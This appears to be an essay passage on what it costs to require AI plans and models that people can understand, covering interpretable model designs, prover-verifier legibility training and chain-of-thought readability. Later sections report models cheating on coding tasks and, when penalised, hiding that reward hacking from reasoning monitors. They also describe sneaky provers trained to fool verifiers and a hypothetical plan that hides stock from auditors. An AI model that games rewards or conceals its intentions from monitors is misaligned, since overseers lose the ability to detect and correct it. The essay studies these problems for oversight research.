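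Statisticians long expected a model with far more parameters than data points to fail. With twelve parameters and twelve months of data, typically only one set of coefficients fits every month exactly, and its predictions for the thirteenth tend to be extreme. With 12,000 parameters, infinitely many sets fit, and a method that favours the smallest coefficients makes much less extreme predictions. Kelly and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a strategy's expected performance keeps improving as the model grows if the preference for small coefficients is strong enough. In their historical test, the complex strategy beat simpler ones and reduced its holdings before 14 of 15 recessions.

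If nobody could explain the 12,000 coefficients, an investor who demanded reasons would have missed these gains. But in 2025 Stefan Nagel of the University of Chicago found a simple account of what the model was doing. With so many random variables, the forecast becomes a weighted sum of the twelve past returns:

*forecast = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₁₂R₁₂*

Here R₁ to R₁₂ are the returns in the training months. Each weight depends on how closely that month's indicators resemble today's. The similarity between today's indicators *x* and those of an earlier month, *xₜ*, is approximately

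*exp(−γ²‖x − xₜ‖²/2)*

where ‖x − xₜ‖ is the distance between them and γ sets how quickly similarity falls as the distance grows.

Most of the indicators change slowly, so the months most like today are usually the most recent ones. The model therefore tends to buy when the market has recently risen, a strategy investors call momentum. When the indicators are changing quickly, today is less like any past month, so all the weights shrink and the model takes a smaller position. Nagel concluded that the model was following momentum and betting less in turbulent times, which happened to work well over the period. He then applied the same method to artificial data in which falls tend to follow rises. The method built the same momentum strategy and performed badly, so it had not learned momentum from the data.

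Nagel's finding means that requiring a forecast people can understand would have sacrificed almost nothing in this example, because an investor could have understood the two-part rule and followed it directly. The finding also shows a danger in trusting opaque forecasts because of their track record. An investor who believed that the model had learned to foresee recessions would have expected it to adapt when conditions changed.

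The same year, Daniel Buncic also criticized Kelly and colleagues for leaving out the intercept, the constant term that lets a model predict the market's usual return when its indicators give no signal. Stocks have risen over the long run, so leaving it out puts simple models at a disadvantage. When Buncic included an intercept and changed how he combined the forecasts, simpler models did better. Álvaro Cartea and colleagues argued that errors in the indicators limit the benefit of adding parameters.

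Kelly and Malamud defended their work later in 2025. Their original paper also reports results for training windows of five and ten years, in which recent months should dominate less. Their mathematical result does not depend on the twelve-month experiment. Complex models may well predict returns better in some markets, but that experiment is poor evidence that people could not have understood the strategy.

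Investors also have a reason to avoid rules that *everyone* understands. In a 2016 study, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published patterns in stock returns. Returns from trading on these patterns were 26% lower after the original researchers' data ended, and 58% lower after publication. Part of the first decline probably occurred because some patterns had been luck, and the further decline suggests that other investors read the research and traded on it. An owner can avoid this by keeping the rule secret, as the company bidding at an auction can.

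### Companies with unusual strategies

A company's owners often depend on other people to understand its plans. Lubomir Litov, Patrick Moreton and Todd Zenger studied this in 2012 using data on US companies from 1985 to 2007. They measured how unusual a company's strategy was by comparing its mix of sales across industries with that of other companies in the same main business.

They expected unusual strategies to be worth more, because a company can seldom earn exceptional profits by doing what its competitors do. They also expected fewer financial analysts to follow such companies. An analyst who covers ten similar drug companies can reuse most of what they learn about one, but a company that combines drugs with seeds and weedkillers needs separate study. The data supported both predictions. Having fewer analysts was also associated with a lower market value, so companies with unusual strategies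 lost part of what they had gained.

Suppose an unusual strategy would make a company worth 10% more than a familiar one would if analysts studied the company as closely as they study its competitors, but thin coverage reduces that gain by 3 points, to 7%. Managers who choose the familiar strategy to attract analysts give up that 7%.

The study cannot establish that the strategies caused the higher values, since successful companies may have more freedom to be unusual. The requirement here also differs from the others in finance. The managers presumably understood their own strategies, and analysts could have understood them with more work, but the effort discouraged those who had many other companies to study. An owner with hundreds of AI plans to review would be under the same pressure to prefer familiar ones.

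Zenger has used as an example the American company Monsanto, which in the late 1990s combined pharmaceuticals, agricultural chemicals and biotechnology. In 1999 analysts at the investment bank PaineWebber wrote that valuing it properly took expertise in all three industries, which Wall Street usually studied separately. They had brought their own specialists together and found that even coordinating work schedules took a lot of effort. They predicted that Monsanto would probably have to change its structure so that investors could value it. In 2000 it merged with the drug company Pharmacia & Upjohn, and the merged company soon separated the agricultural business from the drug business. Nobody can observe what the combined strategy would have been worth if Monsanto had kept it.

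## Evidence from language models built to be readable inside

The numbers inside a language model are unlabelled, unlike those in a loan scorecard, which a loan officer can read because each one stands for a fact about the applicant. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, and billions of learned *weights* determine how each number affects later ones. Training adjusts the weights to predict text well, and nothing in training pushes them towards an arrangement that people can follow. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow.

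Researchers usually train a model first and try to interpret it afterwards. Others change the training so that the model is easier to read from the start, and they can measure how much this reduces performance. Their results are relevant to an owner who wants to understand the model itself, not just the plans it proposes.

In 2022, in an early attempt to build a more readable model, Anthropic changed the formula that each *neuron*, a small unit in the network, applies to its input. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the share of neurons whose behaviour a person could quickly explain rose from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. But the change may have hidden other features of the model and made them even harder to interpret, so a higher share of explainable neurons doesn't necessarily mean that the whole model is easier to understand.

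### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI reported a much more drastic change. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which amounts to removing those connections. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated jobs, and the model has less opportunity to spread one idea across many neurons.

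The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for a *circuit*, the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, or *dense*, model that predicted Python equally well. When the researchers froze only the circuit and left the rest of the sparse model running, the model did much worse at the task, so it needed the circuit to do the task well.

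One of the tasks is to close a quotation. Python accepts single or double quotation marks around text, but the opening and closing marks must match. Near the start of the sparse model, one neuron responds to an opening mark of either kind. Another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one. Much later in the network, an *attention head*, a part that copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to determine where to copy from and copies the second neuron's signal. The model closes the quotation with a double mark if the copied number is positive and a single mark if it is negative. The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough for a person to check them all.

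Reading a circuit can also reveal a mistake before anyone has seen the model make it. In another task, the model must close a list with one square bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If it closed with two brackets whenever the average was above 0.07, two opening brackets among 20 pieces of text would give an average of 0.1, and the model would correctly close with two. Two among 200 would give 0.01, and it would wrongly close with one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed that very long lists caused it. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

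Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Rudin's method for finding short rules also took extra computing, but it found the rearrest rules in under a minute. A sparse model needs so much more computing that an owner with a fixed budget would have to accept worse performance, roughly what an ordinary model could achieve with a hundredth to a thousandth of the money.

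Better software could reduce the penalty, but part of it comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and the nonzero weights in a sparse model are too scattered to form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

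It is less clear how the penalty changes with size. When Gao and colleagues kept a model the same size and forced more of its weights to zero, its circuits shrank but it predicted text less well. When they made the model larger and kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became more capable and easier to read. The best available trade-off between capability and readability therefore improves with size. But dense models also improve with size, and Gao and colleagues do not show whether the gap in computing power between the two kinds of model narrows. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day, and they had picked those three because the circuits looked simple.

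Even in these models, most of the remaining weights have no simple description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed nonzero weights one at a time and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. An AI system wrote short descriptions of those places, and a description counted only if it also worked reliably on new text. Of the weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model, 15% had a good description. The share was 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories and 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture, so sparsity helps. The descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

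### Sorting each prediction into concepts

The company Guide Labs asked for less with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights that it described in August 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, kept a fairly standard network and added a layer just before the output. The layer splits the score that the model gives to each possible word:

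*score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder*

The model has 33,732 labelled concepts, including broad topics, narrow ones and tones of voice. It also forms 101,196 unlabelled concepts during training to capture patterns the labels miss. The remainder is whatever both kinds of concept leave out. If the word "goal" scores 10 in a report on a football match, for example, 5 points might come from a labelled concept for sport, 3 from unlabelled concepts and 2 from the remainder.

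An automated system produced the labels. In a small study, participants saw words typical of a concept and rated how well different labels fit them. The automated labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, and labels written by other people averaged 3.50.

To find out whether the extra layer makes models less capable, Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without it. They did this both for models that write text one piece at a time and for models that, like Steerling-8B, fill in blanks within a block of text. They concluded that the layer reduces capability by a small amount that stays the same as models get larger. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it builds such models and offers Steerling-8B through its own product.

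Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the prediction error, or loss, by about 13% in ordinary models that write from left to right and by about 15% in those with the concept layer. Taken literally, these rates mean the readable models were catching up rather than staying a fixed distance behind. But Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement looks steeper than it would be among large models, because the concept layer put the smallest models at a disadvantage. The layer grows much more slowly than the rest of the network, so it accounted for about 89% of the weights in the smallest model and about 4% in Steerling-8B.

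Steerling-8B's developers describe their experiments as covering a thousandfold range of computing power. However, the budgets they list for the comparison differ by a factor of only about 50, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computing as the largest of them. They report no ordinary model of that size trained in the same way, so the offset at 8 billion weights is unknown. Their best forecast from the small models was a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, which makes its perplexity about 12% higher than forecast. The concept layer may not be the cause, since the large model was also trained on a different mix of data and on a schedule that its developers later judged too aggressive.

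The full-size comparison used six models from other developers, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power as Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, about 11% below the others' average of 57.8%. The other models' individual averages ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests, about 26% below the average for five similar models. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the concept layer, because the models differ in data and design and the others had more computing power. All of them are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

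### What passes through the remainder

The three parts of a score always add up exactly, because the remainder is simply the difference between the full score and what the concepts explain. The sum would be just as exact if the concepts explained almost nothing. Madsen and colleagues therefore measure how much of each prediction passes through concepts:

*share = (|labelled| + |unlabelled|) / (|labelled| + |unlabelled| + |remainder|)*

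The vertical bars mean that the formula uses only the size of each contribution, whether it raises or lowers the score. The share was 87.6% before Steerling-8B was trained to follow instructions and 89.3% afterwards.

These figures are less reassuring than they seem, for two reasons. First, they count labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so they do not show how much came through concepts with names. Second, contributions can cancel out. Suppose labelled concepts add 6 points to a word's score, unlabelled ones subtract 5, and the remainder adds 1.5. Ignoring signs, the concepts account for 11 of 12.5 points, or 88%, but removing the remainder would cut the final score from 2.5 to 1. A small remainder that nobody can read might therefore easily determine which word the model picks.

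The developers tried a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion weights, that had no remainder. Its predictions had to pass entirely through concepts, and performance fell sharply. On HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible of four endings to a passage, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with the remainder. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder, partly because they did not know how the drop in performance would change at larger scale. Their finding of a small, fixed offset therefore applies only to models with the remainder. Without it, the drop might grow, shrink or stay the same as models get larger, and the model would still rely on many unlabelled concepts.

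A labelled concept can also contain information that its label doesn't mention. Madsen and colleagues describe a concept named "sports" that also contains information about gender. In the loan experiment with MONA, a model conveyed applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. Similarly, a bank that checked Steerling's concepts for nationality might find nothing, even if a concept for formal writing contained that information. Madsen and colleagues train the model to keep its labelled and unlabelled concepts distinct, but their measure of overlap between the two rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training.

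### Why the two costs differ so much

OpenAI's method multiplies the computing required by at least 100, while Guide Labs reports a small offset. Both results can be right because the two groups are trying to understand different things. Gao and colleagues want to follow a computation from input to output, one connection at a time, while Madsen and colleagues want to know which concepts contributed at the last step. Steerling-8B has 32 layers that work out which concepts apply, and the concept layer does not show how. An owner might see that the concept "state elections" raised the score of the word "ballot" without learning how the model recognised that the text was about a state election. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

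An owner may also be able to read part of an ordinary model without losing any performance. Gao and colleagues trained a small sparse model to work in step with an existing dense one, with links that translate the internal numbers of each into those of the other. They found the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and changed it from double to single. When they translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect, and they call both results preliminary.

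Covering everything a leading model does in this way would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest covering only a narrow and important set of tasks, such as those involving deception. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of how a model works. They also survey methods that describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. These methods need not reduce performance, because they can leave the model unchanged, but the owner has to trust the description.

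### Readable models and understandable plans

A readable model is neither necessary nor sufficient for an understandable plan. People can follow AlphaZero's reason for moving a bishop too far and letting a pawn drive it back, even though its network is opaque. The method for building a chess tablebase takes only a few sentences to explain, but it produces a 549-move win that nobody can summarise.

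The same is true of plans that language models write. Suppose Steerling-8B writes a proposal for a new warehouse layout. The warehouse's owner could see that concepts such as logistics and formal tone contributed to a sentence in the proposal. This would help explain the sentence's wording, but not why the layout would speed up deliveries. A completely opaque model could write a proposal for the same layout and include the reason that it puts the most popular goods nearest the loading bay. The owner could check that by walking around the building.

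When the network itself is the plan, as with one that adjusts a power grid thousands of times a minute, the comprehension cost includes the cost of making the network readable. OpenAI's sparse models and Steerling-8B don't show what readability would cost in such a network, because both groups studied text and code prediction.

Readable internals would also help an owner who suspects that the stated reasons for a plan are not the real ones. The warehouse layout might speed up deliveries and also hide missing stock from the auditors. The model's explanation could omit the second effect, and even its written reasoning might not match the computation that produced the plan. To check whether hiding the stock influenced the choice, the owner would need to trace the choice back through the network. Gao and colleagues can trace a model's choice of quotation mark this way, but in models far smaller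 than any that could plan a warehouse.

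## Evidence from language models trained to show readable work

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An owner can read this text without interpreting the network. Perhaps an AI could search for a plan in whatever way works best and explain the result afterwards, so that the owner could understand the plan without having restricted the search. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on school mathematics, where they know the right answers.

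### Helpful and sneaky provers

Developers often train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects the steps a model writes out. They trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family in this way on grade-school word problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its written steps became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

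The researchers showed solutions to paid contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. The contractors reliably judged solutions the model wrote before the training. They were slower and made more mistakes with later solutions, especially on problems the model often got wrong, which are the ones an owner most needs to check.

To keep a model's written work easy to check, Kirchner and colleagues used a game related to interactive proofs. A large model, the *prover*, tries to convince a much smaller model, the *verifier*, that its solutions are correct. In its helpful role the prover tries to write correct solutions, and in its sneaky role it tries to write incorrect ones. In each round the researchers first train a verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds, then train the prover against it. The next verifier learns from the new prover's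 misleading solutions.

The researchers score each solution by how convincing the verifier finds it, then subtract the average score for solutions to the same problem. If the adjusted score is zero or less, the prover's reward is −1, whether the solution is right or wrong. If it is above zero, the reward equals the adjusted score when the solution suits the prover's role, and the negative of that score when it doesn't. Suppose the helpful prover, whose role is to write correct solutions, writes three with adjusted scores of 2, 0.5 and −2.5, and only the first is wrong. The rewards are −2, 0.5 and −1. The prover is penalised for the third solution, although it is right, because the verifier found it less convincing than average.

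Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to spot mistakes.

By the end of the main experiment, the helpful prover had become much more accurate, and contractors could check its solutions as well as they could check the starting model's. The game used no human judgements, so training the prover for a small machine checker had also helped people. A pilot study with some design flaws found that the training also made the sneaky prover better at fooling people. Its later solutions contained subtler errors, such as turning one sentence of the problem into the wrong equation, and contractors caught fewer of them.

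The game worked only when the verifier was neither too small nor too large relative to the prover. Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose work was hard to check. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues did not tune the training for every size, so these limits may not be firm.

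### The size of the legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%. The difference is 20 percentage points, or a quarter of the other model's correct answers.

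The comprehension cost of these school mathematics problems is zero, because every one has a solution that a schoolchild could follow and that is as good as any other. The 20-point loss is large, but it arose because the training failed to find correct, readable solutions that exist.

Some of the loss may come from how the experiment was set up. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same network given different instructions, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this is why the helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round. They also made the model use the same text to work out an answer and to justify it, which they acknowledge may have made the loss look larger than it needs to be.

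The contractors' task was also closer to checking a solution than to understanding the model. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution, which people can check, from an explanation of how the model reached it.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the job of solving a problem from the job of making the solution easy to check, and Kim and Lee tried it. They first trained a *solver* only to get the right answer. They then left it unchanged and trained a second model, the *translator*, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller verifier could check. The translator also had a "sneaky" role, in which it was given the right answer and wrote a convincing argument for a wrong one.

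The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, and the problems were again grade-school mathematics. On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%. A prover that Kim and Lee trained in the older way, with one model doing both jobs, got 22.3%. Measured against the solver's score, the tax fell from 34.7 points to 0.1 points, or about one problem in 1,024.

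A translator that copied the solver's text word for word would have kept all of its accuracy, so this result is not very impressive. It matters more whether the translations were easier to check, and the evidence for that is weak. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had become more robust. The honest translations also became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

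Kim and Lee say another main cause of the older method's low score could have been that its prover had to write a checkable proof without reasoning about the problem first. It is therefore unclear how much of the 34.7 points they recovered by separating the two jobs.

In the game, the verifier commits to a way of scoring solutions, and the translator then responds as well as it can in both roles. Kim and Lee also prove that at any *equilibrium*, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the honest translator always keeps the solver's answer. The verifier then accepts the honest translator's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect solution.

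The proof starts from the fact that a perfect verifier would make no mistakes. A verifier that moves first and is able to score perfectly will therefore choose a scoring method that leads to no mistakes. Under that method, the sneaky translator cannot get a wrong solution accepted, because if such a solution existed, the translator would find and use it, and the verifier would make a mistake.

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that a perfect judge is available. The verifier sees the original problem, so a perfect judge could solve it alone and compare answers. The theorem would then hold even if the translator wrote down only the answer. But owners need explanations because they can't solve the problem themselves. The theorem also assumes that both sides always find their best response, which training does not guarantee.

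Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution, even if the steps in between are completely different. Their translations met this standard 99.8% of the time on the test. The translator must also keep the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43% of the total. Kim and Lee knew the right answers, so they could penalise convincing arguments for wrong ones during training. An owner who doesn't know the right answer has to rely on the verifier to reject wrong ones.

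### Keeping the reasoning in one language

A developer can also reward readable reasoning directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, by rewarding only correct answers and use of the required format. DeepSeek put no other limits on the reasoning because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones. The model's accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

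For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language:

*language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning*

To measure this reward's effect on performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model of about 7 billion weights with and without it. The version trained with the reward did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse at coding. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

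The requirement is very mild, since a page of English nonsense would earn the full reward. The small loss therefore doesn't show that the loss would stay small if people had to be able to follow the reasoning.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found that models did significantly worse on a set of competition problems when forced to use one language than when free to mix English and Chinese. But the researchers imposed the restriction on models that had already learned to mix languages. DeepSeek's comparison is a better guide to how much a restriction reduces performance because its model could learn to work within the restriction.

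Readability also depends on the reader. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a small model trained to reason and answer in the language of the question. When the researchers removed the reward for doing so, the model became more accurate but answered every question in English. Only an owner who reads English could have understood those answers.

### Whether stronger models write less readable reasoning

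Even in one language, reasoning can skip steps that a weaker reader needs. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested this on 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 openly available models. The problems came from mathematics competitions, graduate-level science and law school admission tests. The researchers gave two much weaker models longer and longer beginnings of each piece, had them finish the problem each time, and averaged their accuracy.

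More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the weak models. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.39, and controlling for the length of the reasoning barely changed it. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 81% of the problems right but ranked eleventh of the twelve for usefulness.

But the pattern has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were also among the four most accurate models, and they ranked first and third for usefulness. The twelve models also differ in size, data and training, so the correlation can't show how much accuracy any one of them would lose by writing more clearly.

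Reasoning that helps a weak model may still be a poor explanation for a person. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 both wrote long reasoning that often repeated itself and changed approach. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in a model's reasoning complained that long, repetitive text overloaded them and that they lost track of the argument when the model went back to correct itself. Some checked steps with a web search instead. An owner might do better to read a short translation and leave the full text to a machine checker.

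*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) compares different ways of training the same model. Rewarding only correct answers lowered the readability of the reasoning by 2.1 points from a starting score above 90. Training the model to actually use its written reasoning raised readability by 1.5 points. The drop was much smaller than the collapse Kirchner and colleagues saw, so training for correctness does not always make reasoning unintelligible.

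All these models still reasoned in words, so the results don't show how much performance an owner would give up by forbidding a model to reason entirely in the numbers inside its network.

### Readable reasoning that leaves things out

A clearly written explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what produced the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step of a model's reasoning influenced the answer and tests whether the text alone reveals which steps mattered. The text revealed this reasonably well when the answer was wrong but hardly at all when it was right. An owner could therefore read all the reasoning behind a successful plan and still not know which considerations determined the plan.

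Written reasoning is still useful evidence. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that models often wrote down their intention to cheat on coding tasks. A monitor that could read this reasoning detected the cheating much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final output. This works only while the model keeps writing down its intentions, and training can make it stop.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

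Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and the model's reasoning mentioned about 89 of them. After a 26% rise there would be 126, and the reasoning would mention about 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would think hacking had fallen by about 10%, when it had risen by 26%.

In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. The evidence for the rise in hacking itself is weaker, because Google inferred the rise from features of the solutions in a single small run.

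Anthropic has made similar mistakes more than once, according to the essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The essay warns that if developers start training later models on the affected models' reasoning, the later models may also learn to leave things out of their reasoning.

Penalising only a model's final output may still make its reasoning less candid. In the toy experiments of *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model only for admitting in its final output that it had cheated. The model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning too. An owner who trains one model both to plan and to write explanations that people approve of could therefore lose its candid reasoning.

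This is a reason to use Kim and Lee's separate translator, independent of accuracy. Their method trains only the translator, not the solver, to convince a verifier. The owner can keep the solver's original reasoning and have a monitor compare it with the translator's version. The solver's reasoning may still be incomplete, but the translator's training has not made it worse.

### When a translated explanation is enough

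Whether a translated explanation meets an owner's requirement depends on what the owner wants to learn from it. If they want to know whether a plan is good, the explanation must make claims that they can check and that together are enough to show the plan is good. It doesn't have to match the AI's own reasoning. For example, a correct solution to a school problem meets this requirement however the model found it.

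Plans are harder because they have more than one effect. Suppose a translator explained the warehouse layout by saying that it puts popular goods near the loading bay, but didn't mention the hidden stock. It would still count as faithful by Kim and Lee's definition, because it recommends the same layout as the solver. The owner would understand one good reason for the plan, but might approve a layout they would have rejected if they had known about the hidden stock.

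An owner who wants the AI's actual reasons can test the stated ones. They could tell the AI that different goods have become popular and have it plan again. If the layout stays the same, popularity probably didn't determine it. They could also tell the AI that the auditors will count the stock in a different way. If the layout changes, that would be a warning that the counting method may have influenced it. But these tests can only expose reasons that the owner thinks to vary.

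Some plans may have no explanation that the owner can follow, in which case a translator can't remove the comprehension cost. Suppose an AI produces the best possible schedule for each of 100 factories, each worth 100, and the translator can explain 70 of them. If the owner rejects the other 30 and keeps the old schedules, worth 80 each, the average is 94. If the AI instead looks for the best schedule it can explain at those 30 factories, and finds ones worth 95, the average is 98.5. The comprehension cost is then 1.5, but an owner who lets the AI search freely and then accepts or rejects the result loses 6. The AI therefore has to take the requirement into account during the search, at least when its first choice can't be explained.

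Training a translator this way also requires a supply of problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model that learns to explain such problems clearly will explain others clearly too, but they used only one set of school problems and did not test this. No such supply exists for long-term plans, so a company would have to trust that a translator trained on mathematics would explain strategy just as faithfully.

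## Whether the gap must widen as AI improves

The argument that the gap must widen is that a better planner searches more plans, but people can follow only a limited number of them, so the best plan gets further ahead of the best understandable one. No experiment has measured this gap on the same tasks for planners ranging from weak to strong. Guide Labs came closest when it reported a small, fixed offset for models like Steerling-8B, but that result concerns readable models, not understandable plans. The argument is also incomplete, as a simple calculation shows.

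### A toy model

This model is an illustration, not an estimate of anything real. Suppose the value of each plan is an independent random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Whether people can understand a plan has nothing to do with its value, and the AI always finds the best plan in the set it searches. The expected value of the best of *n* plans is then

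*E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx*

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. This comes to 3.241 for a thousand plans, 4.863 for a million and 6.088 for a billion.

Suppose an AI searches a million plans, and people can understand 1,000 of them. The expected gap is 4.863 − 3.241, or about 1.6 standard deviations. A better AI then searches a billion plans. If people can still understand only 1,000, the gap grows to 6.088 − 3.241, or about 2.8. But if they can still understand one plan in a thousand, they can now understand a million, and the gap shrinks to 6.088 − 4.863, or about 1.2.

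The gap would stay at 1.6 if the understandable set grew to roughly 145,000 plans. So in this model, when the AI searches 1,000 times as many plans, people need to understand only about 145 times as many to keep the gap from widening.

Value and understandability may be related in practice. Simple plans have fewer parts that can fail, but a plan that exploits many details of a situation may be both better and harder to follow. To see the effect, give each plan an understandability score, also normally distributed, and let people understand only the plans with the highest scores. The top thousandth of scores average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. If scores and values have a correlation of 0.3, the values of these plans average 0.3 × 3.37, or about 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.96. The best of 1,000 is then worth about 1.0 + 0.96 × 3.24 = 4.1, and the gap is about 0.8. The same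 calculation gives the other entries:

| Plans searched | Plans people can understand | Gap if correlation is −0.3 | Gap if unrelated | Gap if correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Even a weak correlation greatly changes the size of the gap, but it does not change the direction of the trend here. In every column, the gap widens if the number of understandable plans stays fixed and narrows if their share stays fixed.

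How plan values are distributed can change whether the gap widens or narrows. Under a bell curve, very good plans are extremely rare, so each further increase in search adds less. If values followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and people could understand a constant one in a thousand plans, the gap would stay at about 6.9. If the chance of a plan being worth more than *v* fell only as 1/*v*², a thousandfold increase in search would multiply the gap by about 32, even if the share of understandable plans stayed constant. Fields where a few plans are worth far more than the rest, such as founding companies, may be closer to this last case.

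### How long a faithful explanation must be

In the toy model, the number of understandable plans is an assumption. Some mathematicians have instead tried to derive limits on explanation from the complexity of the task. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that, apart from a constant and some logarithmic terms,

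*E[−log₂ Q(Y|X)] + E[length of explanation in bits] ≥ E[C(Y|X)]*

Here X is an input, Y is the correct output, and E is the average over the cases the AI is used on. Q(Y|X) is the probability the AI assigns to the correct output, so the first term, the expected log-perplexity, is low for a good AI. C(Y|X) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces Y given X. The explanation must be completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision.

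The proof turns the explanation into a program for the correct output, Y. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities, and a standard code can then specify Y in about −log₂ Q(Y|X) more bits. The explanation and these extra bits together produce Y, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces Y.

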